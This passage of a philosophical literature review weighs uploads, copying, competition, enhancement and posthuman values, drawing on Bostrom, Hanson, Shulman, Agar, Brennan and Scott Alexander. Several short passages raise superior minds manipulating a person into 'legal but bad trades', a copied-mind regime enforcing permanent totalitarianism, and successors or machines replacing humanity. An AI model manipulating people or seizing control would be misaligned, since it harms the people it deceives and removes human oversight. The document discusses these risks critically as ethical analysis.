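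Limits on copying would have to apply almost everywhere, however. A rule that covered 99% of the world's computers would leave out 1%, the share the fast type started with. Shulman expects that a country that allowed unrestricted copying could double its economy in weeks and overtake countries that restricted it, which would then be tempted to drop their rules. *The Age of Em* accepts that strong global limits could prevent the fall in wages but says they would need surveillance that is hard to manage.

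Hanson opposes a ban because he thinks it would only delay the change. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first few people to upload could run faster and fill more jobs with copies before anyone else caught up. He thinks politicians who feel forced to act should tax uploads and copies and give the money to those who lose out. He admits that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

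### One authority

Another reply is that a single authority could end the competition. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a body that can settle major questions for the whole world, which might be a democratic government, a powerful AI or a set of rules that enforces itself. He concludes that under some conditions only global control over which traits succeed could prevent the two bad outcomes he describes. A singleton could tax efficient but joyless minds rather than ban them, and subsidise those that still play and love, so that enjoying life would no longer put anyone at a disadvantage.

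Shulman explains how superorganisms might enforce such rules. Copies of a single trusted mind could staff a police force or civil service, possibly with one copy for each of the other residents, and fresh copies could replace them before their loyalties changed. Rival states could send joint inspection teams, with one member from each state's superorganism. Each member could raise the alarm independently, but only through short public messages. Regularly restoring the team to an earlier saved state would erase any military secrets it had learned.

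Shulman says the same methods could uphold a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Human dictators grow old and depend on officials who may turn against them, but a regime policed by identical copies would have neither weakness. It would make permanent the power that C. S. Lewis feared in his conditioners.

Timing is also a problem. In the worked example, the fast type would have about half the votes after 48 rounds and might see no reason to limit itself. A singleton also has to form before colonists spread too far through space for anyone to enforce anything. Shulman therefore recommends shaping the character of the first emulations through selection and testing, in the hope that they will set up the authority while their values are still humane. This order seems best, but it puts a great deal of trust in the first few uploads.

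### Living on wealth

One reply is that people with money can keep unprofitable values. Other types may grow faster, but on this view everyone else would not have to change or disappear as a result.

Suppose Ruth's upload and a rival each own half the world's wealth, which earns 5% a year. The rival reinvests everything. Ruth spends a fifth of her income on her sons, music and free care for patients, so her wealth grows by 4%. After 100 years she owns only 28% of the total but is 50 times as rich as when she started. After 200 years she owns 13% and is about 2,500 times as rich, and nothing has forced her to give up what she loves. Hanson expects something like this for uploads who resist copying. They could live indefinitely and get steadily richer, but as a marginal group.

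Ruth might even keep her full share by investing everything now and spending it later. A mind that cares about something besides growth doesn't have to grow more slowly if it can put that thing off. But some of what people value can't wait, and Ruth's sons will grow up long before she stops investing. After 200 years of doing nothing but investing, she also might no longer want to stop.

All of this depends on others respecting Ruth's property. Sotala and Yampolskiy borrow a warning from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because engines had made most horses' work worth less than their feed. Horses owned nothing, though, so a closer comparison for Ruth is a pensioner, whose savings younger people could seize but generally don't. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that much cleverer minds might not need to seize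 anything, because they could talk her into a long series of legal but bad trades.

Hanson thinks outright robbery is unlikely if uploads and humans live and work together. In his analogy, short people could band together and kill tall people, but they would then have to worry that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between separate groups, so he warns against banishing uploads to space or treating them as property.

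So wealth might protect Ruth's values in her own life, but it would not give them much influence over the wider future, where their share would keep shrinking.

### People with implants or edited genes

The same pressure acts on biological people, but usually far more slowly. Besides having long generations, they pass on their values unreliably. Suppose a group has 10% more children than everyone else, but a share m of those children grow up with ordinary values. While the group is small, it gains ground only if

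1.1 × (1 − m) > 1

so it must lose fewer than about 9% of its children. Few parents are that successful, whereas every copy of an upload starts with all of its original's values.

A group with very large families can grow even if many of its children leave. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. If other families had two children, the Hutterites could have lost three quarters of theirs to the outside world and still increased their share of the population. If none had left and nothing else had changed, they could have gone from 1% of the population to 99% in about six generations. But Hutterite families later became much smaller, and Hanson thinks the modern world changes too fast for this sort of evolution to keep up.

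Gene editing would let parents introduce new traits deliberately, but only one generation at a time. Genes influence temperament but don't determine what a person cares about. If many parents chose traits that helped their children get ahead at work, the average temperament might shift noticeably within a few generations, which leaves people time to object.

Implants could spread much faster because they do not depend on births. If the ratio of users to non-users doubled every year, an implant would go from 1% of people to 99% in about 13 years. Workers who refused it might lose their jobs to those who accepted, so Bostrom's worry about handing thought over to modules applies to implants as well. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a module could give its users a large competitive advantage even if it altered their values. But each user would keep a biological brain that nobody could copy, so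 an employer who wanted a million willing nurses would have to persuade a million people. Many users could also have the device switched off.

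## Whether a posthuman life would still contain what people care about

Someone who becomes posthuman could keep all their values and still have a life that lacks the things they value. They might still value friendship after outgrowing everyone they could be friends with, or still love a hard-fought game when nobody they know can give them one. Bostrom thinks posthuman lives could contain more of what people care about. Agar, who opposes radical enhancement, thinks many of the best things in life depend on human limits.

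### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be very good for most people now alive to become posthuman. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Someone might agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than their own, but they would gain nothing by turning into Haydn if they lost all their memories, goals and personality. Bostrom leaves aside cost, danger and the effects on society.

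Bostrom starts with health. In one survey he cites, only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said it would be worth living that long even if they had to watch their diet, exercise, and avoid alcohol and stress. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. He thinks very old people are the best judges of whether life at their age is worth having, and most of them want more of it. He sees no reason this should change just past the oldest age anyone has reached.

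The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an immortal life would eventually become unbearably boring. Blackford cites Richard Momeyer's reply that the world is too varied for people to run out of new experiences and that desires such as hunger renew themselves. Agar used to worry more that people who did not age would become terrified of accidents, because they would have centuries to lose. This seems doubtful, since twenty-year-olds have far more years to lose than seventy-year-olds yet take more risks.

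Bostrom observes that gifted people seem at least as keen to improve their mental abilities as everyone else. Money and fame might explain this, so he imagines people in solitary confinement for life with books, paints and musical instruments. He expects that the most musically gifted would still practise the most. If so, ability is worth having for its own sake, and improving it is still valuable near the top of the human range. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and that some people may have become gifted because they were unusually keen.

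Emotion is the hardest of the three to assess. Children cannot understand why romantic love matters so much to adults, and Bostrom suggests that adults may be equally ignorant of feelings that only posthumans could have. He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. If a sage climbed the ridge and saw unexplored plains, forests and sea, it would be strange for the tribe to assume that everything valuable was in the valley.

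To support his second claim, Bostrom lists conditions under which someone who became posthuman would most plausibly remain the same person. They would gain new abilities gradually, freely choosing each step. They would keep their old abilities and sometimes use them, and they would keep their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships. The change would also make sense as part of their life story. He doesn't think every condition is essential. Toddlers change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. If people normally matured into posthumans, he argues, we would feel sorry for anyone who didn't.

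This is a good argument that some posthuman lives would be worth living, but it doesn't show how likely those lives are. The comparison with growing up is also incomplete, because children grow up into an existing society of adults that is ready for them to join. Bostrom assumes that posthumans would also have a society suited to them, but the first ones would not.

### Agar's case for staying near human limits

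Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which he defines as raising abilities to levels within or close to what humans can already reach. Radical enhancement raises them far beyond those levels. The boundary is vague, but some cases are clear. Blackford notes that people could argue about whether a drug that let someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds was a radical enhancement, but technology that let them run like a cheetah clearly would be.

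Agar's view draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods, as Danaher (2014) explains in *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement*. In chess, prize money is an external good because it is separate from the game, while planning a strategy and working out an endgame are internal goods because they exist only in the playing. If only external goods mattered, more ability would never make life worse. If internal goods matter too, more ability may make life worse beyond some point. For example, an extra 100 IQ points might improve someone's life, but an extra 500 might make it worse.

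Agar thinks people value many activities because they can imagine themselves doing them. A spectator who has run for a bus has some idea of what a sprinter is doing. According to IEET's *Should we bet on radical enhancement?*, Agar argues that humans cannot accurately imagine the activities of radically enhanced beings, and so are right not to care about those activities. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) gives loving a spouse and loving Jane Austen's novels as examples of things people care about. People care about Austen for what she reveals about human beings, which a posthuman might find no more interesting than a study of mice.

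He doesn't think posthuman lives are worse in themselves. He sees nothing objectively inferior about being a chimpanzee either, but given what he values, becoming one would be a mistake for him. So he could accept Bostrom's first claim. They disagree about the second, whether the change would be good for the person who makes it.

Bostrom replies that people who learn to appreciate difficult music can still enjoy folk songs, and that anyone who finds old challenges too easy can take on harder ones. Danaher also doubts that valuing greater ability means ignoring internal goods. A mind too good for chess could play a harder game with planning and endgames of its own. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, sides with Agar, pointing out that few humans take much pleasure in picking lice out of each other's hair. But humans still enjoy play, food and the touch of those they are fond of, as chimpanzees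 do, so simple pleasures can evidently survive a large gain in intelligence.

Goods that depend on a limit are more at risk. In *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), Kaj Sotala suggests that technology could damage things people hold dear by removing the constraints that made them possible. For example, courage needs danger, and generosity means little to someone who can have unlimited amounts of everything. Bostrom answers that posthumans could still be vulnerable and dependent in some ways. That is true, but most reasons for becoming posthuman are reasons to reduce that vulnerability and dependence.

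### A mother who outgrows her son

Suppose Ruth becomes thousands of times more intelligent while her younger son is nine. She meets all of Bostrom's conditions. The change was gradual, and she chose it. She remembers everything and loves her son as much as before. On Sundays they play chess, and afterwards he tells her what has been worrying him.

Much of this could survive. Ruth was already far better at chess than a nine-year-old, and she never loved him for playing well. She could limit how many moves ahead she looks, just as strong players sometimes start without a queen to make a game more even. She would notice sooner when he was unhappy, and she might have endless patience.

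But in an ordinary family the gap closes as the child grows up. He might beat her at chess at twenty, give her good advice at forty, and look after her when she was old. None of this would happen now. She would foresee most of what he was about to say, and he would have no idea what else she was thinking about. Even if she kindly held back, they would no longer be making an effort together. Agar describes the reverse case, and thinks it reasonable for people not to want posthuman children, who might regard their parents as contemptibly primitive.

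So Ruth could still care for her son, but she would lose much of what depends on their being equals, such as being understood, needed or surprised by him. Agar is right that this is a real loss, but wrong that it always outweighs the gains. If Ruth would otherwise die when her son was ten, both of them would surely prefer that she become posthuman.

The case also exposes a weakness in Bostrom's treatment of commitments. He imagines a Mr Bloggs whose wife wishes above all that he not become posthuman, and accepts that the change might then be bad for Mr Bloggs overall. He considers this a special case, because most commitments are easier to fulfil with greater abilities. Greater abilities do make it easier to keep a promise to finish a book or pay for someone's education, but they help less with a commitment to share a life with somebody, and most people have a child, partner or friend who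 could not or would not change with them.

### Many moderate steps

If the problem is the gap between people, one solution is for everyone to change together. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes that each generation make only a moderate improvement on the last. After enough generations, people would have abilities that seem radical to us, but nobody would have gone through a radical change. Each generation would have books, sports and friendships suited to its own limits, and could decide to stop there.

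To make this work, Brennan measures each person's starting point at about the age of two. People must receive all the gains of earlier generations before birth or in early childhood, when they have no settled values to disrupt. As adults, they may add only a moderate improvement of their own. If the only available next step is a radical one, Brennan thinks society should not take it.

Brennan's scheme of gradual enhancement across generations is the best reply to Agar, because parents and children would never be far apart. If each generation gained one standard deviation of intelligence, a child would typically be 15 IQ points ahead of its parents, a gap many families already live with. Agar argues against gradual change that dementia is no less bad when it comes on slowly. That objection works for a person who changes slowly over one lifetime, but not for Brennan's scheme, in which nobody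 loses anything they had.

The scheme has two serious drawbacks. First, it is extremely slow. At one standard deviation per 25-year generation, reaching the seven standard deviations that Benson-Tilsen wants would take 175 years, and Brennan admits that most transhumanists alive today would benefit very little. Second, it doesn't prevent a loss to humanity as a whole. Brennan grants that the final generation might care about us no more than we care about *Homo erectus*, and replies that this loss would come with progress. But calling it progress assumes that the final generation's lives would be better, which is the point in dispute.

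### Choosing a life nobody has lived

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot make some choices rationally in the usual way, by considering how good each outcome would be for them and how likely it is. This method fails for transformative experiences because a person cannot know what such an experience is like without having it, and having it changes the preferences they would use to judge it. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. Your vampire friends all say they love it and would never go back, but you cannot tell whether the life is good or whether becoming vampires only made them like it.

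Becoming posthuman would be even harder to judge, because there are no posthumans to ask. Paul's problem also weakens Bostrom's argument that the very old can serve as judges. Bostrom adds that able-bodied people often think they would rather die than be paraplegic, while most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. That is good evidence that able-bodied people misjudge disability, but it also shows how far people adapt to a new life. A posthuman could adapt to almost anything, particularly if somebody had redesigned their feelings.

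Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. A stronger reply seems to be that her argument applies mainly to choices people make for the sake of how life will feel. Ruth doesn't need to know what being posthuman feels like to ask whether her posthuman self would look after her sons or tell her patients the truth. Those questions are about what she would do, and other people could check some of the answers. So for someone who mainly wants to pass on human values, much of the choice doesn't depend on how the new life would feel.

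Ruth still has to decide whose standards to use. Agar says parents should stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army, because most children want to grow up, and the adult they become will be better informed. Adults who expect to become posthuman should defer to their future selves in the same way, but adults who don't expect to change can ignore what a posthuman would think of their marriages. This gives no answer to anyone who is still deciding, because their decision determines whose judgement counts.

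Blackford thinks people have no real alternative to using their current values, including their openness to change. Borrowing an example from the philosopher Agnes Callard, he compares becoming posthuman to a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself", though with much higher risks. Ruth's openness to change has limits, so it doesn't justify every change. She is willing to be surprised by what she comes to enjoy, but not to stop loving her sons, so she has a reason to refuse some changes even if she would later be glad of them.

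Holm (2016) is more pessimistic, concluding in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future* that it is close to impossible to assess whether a posthuman future is ethically desirable. If he is right, nobody, including Bostrom, can show that such a future would be good or bad. People would still have to choose, because refusing to change is also a choice with unknown results. The best reply is that we can judge parts of a posthuman future without assessing all of it. Even without knowing how posthumans would spend their time, we can say that a future in which they kept slaves or felt nothing would be bad. Bostrom's early stages, where a bad knee heals and difficult books begin to make sense, are also easy to judge. Holm's conclusion is much more convincing about the later stages, from the 170th birthday party onward.

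### Human nature and equal dignity

According to the philosopher Stefan Sorgner's *On Transhumanism*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism the most dangerous idea in the world partly because of problems of social justice. Fukuyama thinks people have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters more than differences in beauty, skin colour or intelligence. If some people changed that essence in themselves, they might claim greater rights, and the rest could no longer appeal to a shared nature.

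Agar has a similar worry. He says there are currently three levels of moral status. Rocks have none, animals such as sheep have some, and persons have the most. Posthumans might add a fourth level above persons, and then treat humans as humans treat laboratory animals.

The usual reply is that rights depend on being a person, not on species or degree of ability. Anyone who can reason, make plans and understand what others owe them counts as a person, so a brilliant physicist has no more right to life than someone who struggles with arithmetic. This seems right as ethics, and the sociologist James Hughes hopes that humans, posthumans and chimpanzees will one day share rights on this basis. But Bronstein points out that chimpanzees have no such protection now, and that even animal rights campaigners would usually save a human first. Fukuyama fears what powerful beings would believe, and they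 might not accept even a sound argument for equality.

Fukuyama also thinks human nature is too complicated to alter safely. *Posthuman Horizons and Realities* summarises his view that trying to change the foundations of core human values with biotechnology could be disastrous. Good traits may depend on bad ones. Without aggression, for example, people might not defend themselves, and without jealousy they might not love. Blackford answers with the philosopher Allen Buchanan's argument that people already judge some parts of human nature to be bad, so changing those parts is not wrong in principle if the good ones survive. Fukuyama would reply that nobody knows how to separate them. That is true so far, and it makes a strong case for caution, though not for a permanent ban.

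### People who decline to change

Brennan expects some people to refuse every enhancement, and compares them to the Amish, who avoid much of modern technology. They could keep nearly everything Agar values, including their families, their religions, football matches between human players, and novels about human beings. But they would lose their place at the front of science. Agar worries that human scientists would know that posthumans had answered the great questions, but would be unable to understand the answers. That would be a real loss for scientists, but most people are already in this position with quantum physics and live happily enough.

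The safety of unaugmented people is a bigger concern than their enjoyment. The Amish do well partly because other people's laws protect them. In 1972, for instance, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Amish also own land and sell things their neighbours want. Unaugmented people might have little to sell, so they would depend even more on the law and on whatever property they had. Bronstein describes Agar's fear that people with a thousand years to live would have strong reasons to test risky medicines on people with eighty.

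Equal legal rights would help, especially if governments established them before anyone became much more powerful than everyone else. Giving unaugmented people a share in government that others could not vote away would help too. But posthumans would have to want to honor these protections. Blackford thinks it important that humans and posthumans keep feeling spontaneous empathy for each other, and so recommends introducing enhancements cautiously. Ruth is posthuman, and her ties to her son and his unaugmented friends may make them safer. A posthuman community that formed far away from ordinary people would have no such ties.

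Refusing also needs to be a free choice. Bronstein notes that people too poor to get malaria treatment would not be declining enhancement, because nobody would offer it to them. Someone who refuses at thirty may also regret it at sixty, when everyone else has been enhanced. Brennan would let such people catch up in one large step, despite the risk to their identity, after the kind of medical assessment and consent that some countries require for voluntary euthanasia. This would make refusing less risky, but it might also lead to pressure to accept enhancement.

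### Successors without human values

Successionists think that more capable beings should inherit the future even if they don't share human values. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander recounts a quarrel at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party, where Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. He also quotes a website of the effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. They write that they have "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

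Successionists have different reasons for their view. The writer Ted Chu, whom Blackford discusses, thinks human happiness is worthwhile only as a means of serving the evolution of the universe, and wants humans to create "cosmic beings" that will carry it on. Others would accept any successor that was happy enough. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* reports that some effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, think futures containing hedonium could be extremely good. Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. On this view, the things people would work to preserve in the superhuman scenario don't matter.

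Blackford replies to Chu that nobody has any reason to serve a cosmic purpose unless it serves something they already value. Evolution cannot give anyone an obligation. This is a good reply to Chu but not to the hedonists, who value pleasure for its own sake and think everyone else should too. Their opponents have to argue that love, knowledge and freedom also matter, which most people believe on reflection.

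By contrast, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* that keeping humanity human should be one of our main long-term goals. He treats it as a basic moral principle that a future has moral worth only if we can recognise it as human. That seems too strict, because the joy and suffering of kind and happy beings would still matter even if we could not recognise their way of life as human.

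Alexander's answer falls between these extremes. He can imagine a future he would accept, in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics and philosophy, make art that humans cannot follow, and remember humanity fondly. He thinks the default outcome lies between that future and one in which an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips. He hopes successionists will consider whether the successors would be conscious, be separate individuals, and care about art, science and philosophy. Competition could remove any of these traits. He doesn't expect merging with machines to solve the problem. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone, but eventually the humans had nothing to add.

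Even if the successors had all these qualities, Alexander would still object to some ways of replacing humanity. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than humans, and they have hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want to stop them, and argues that this would not be prejudice, just as it was not racist for Native Americans to object to English colonists wiping them out. He says people have rights to life, liberty and property, and a species that ignored those rights would not be as superior as it believed.

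This is a good answer to anyone who would accept a violent takeover, and it applies equally to posthumans who began as humans. Ruth's human origins would not entitle her to take her neighbours' homes. But the answer doesn't settle what to think of a peaceful replacement. In the future Alexander finds acceptable, humans may die out because they prefer robots to one another. This would violate nobody's rights, but someone who values human families could reasonably regret it and try to persuade people to choose differently.
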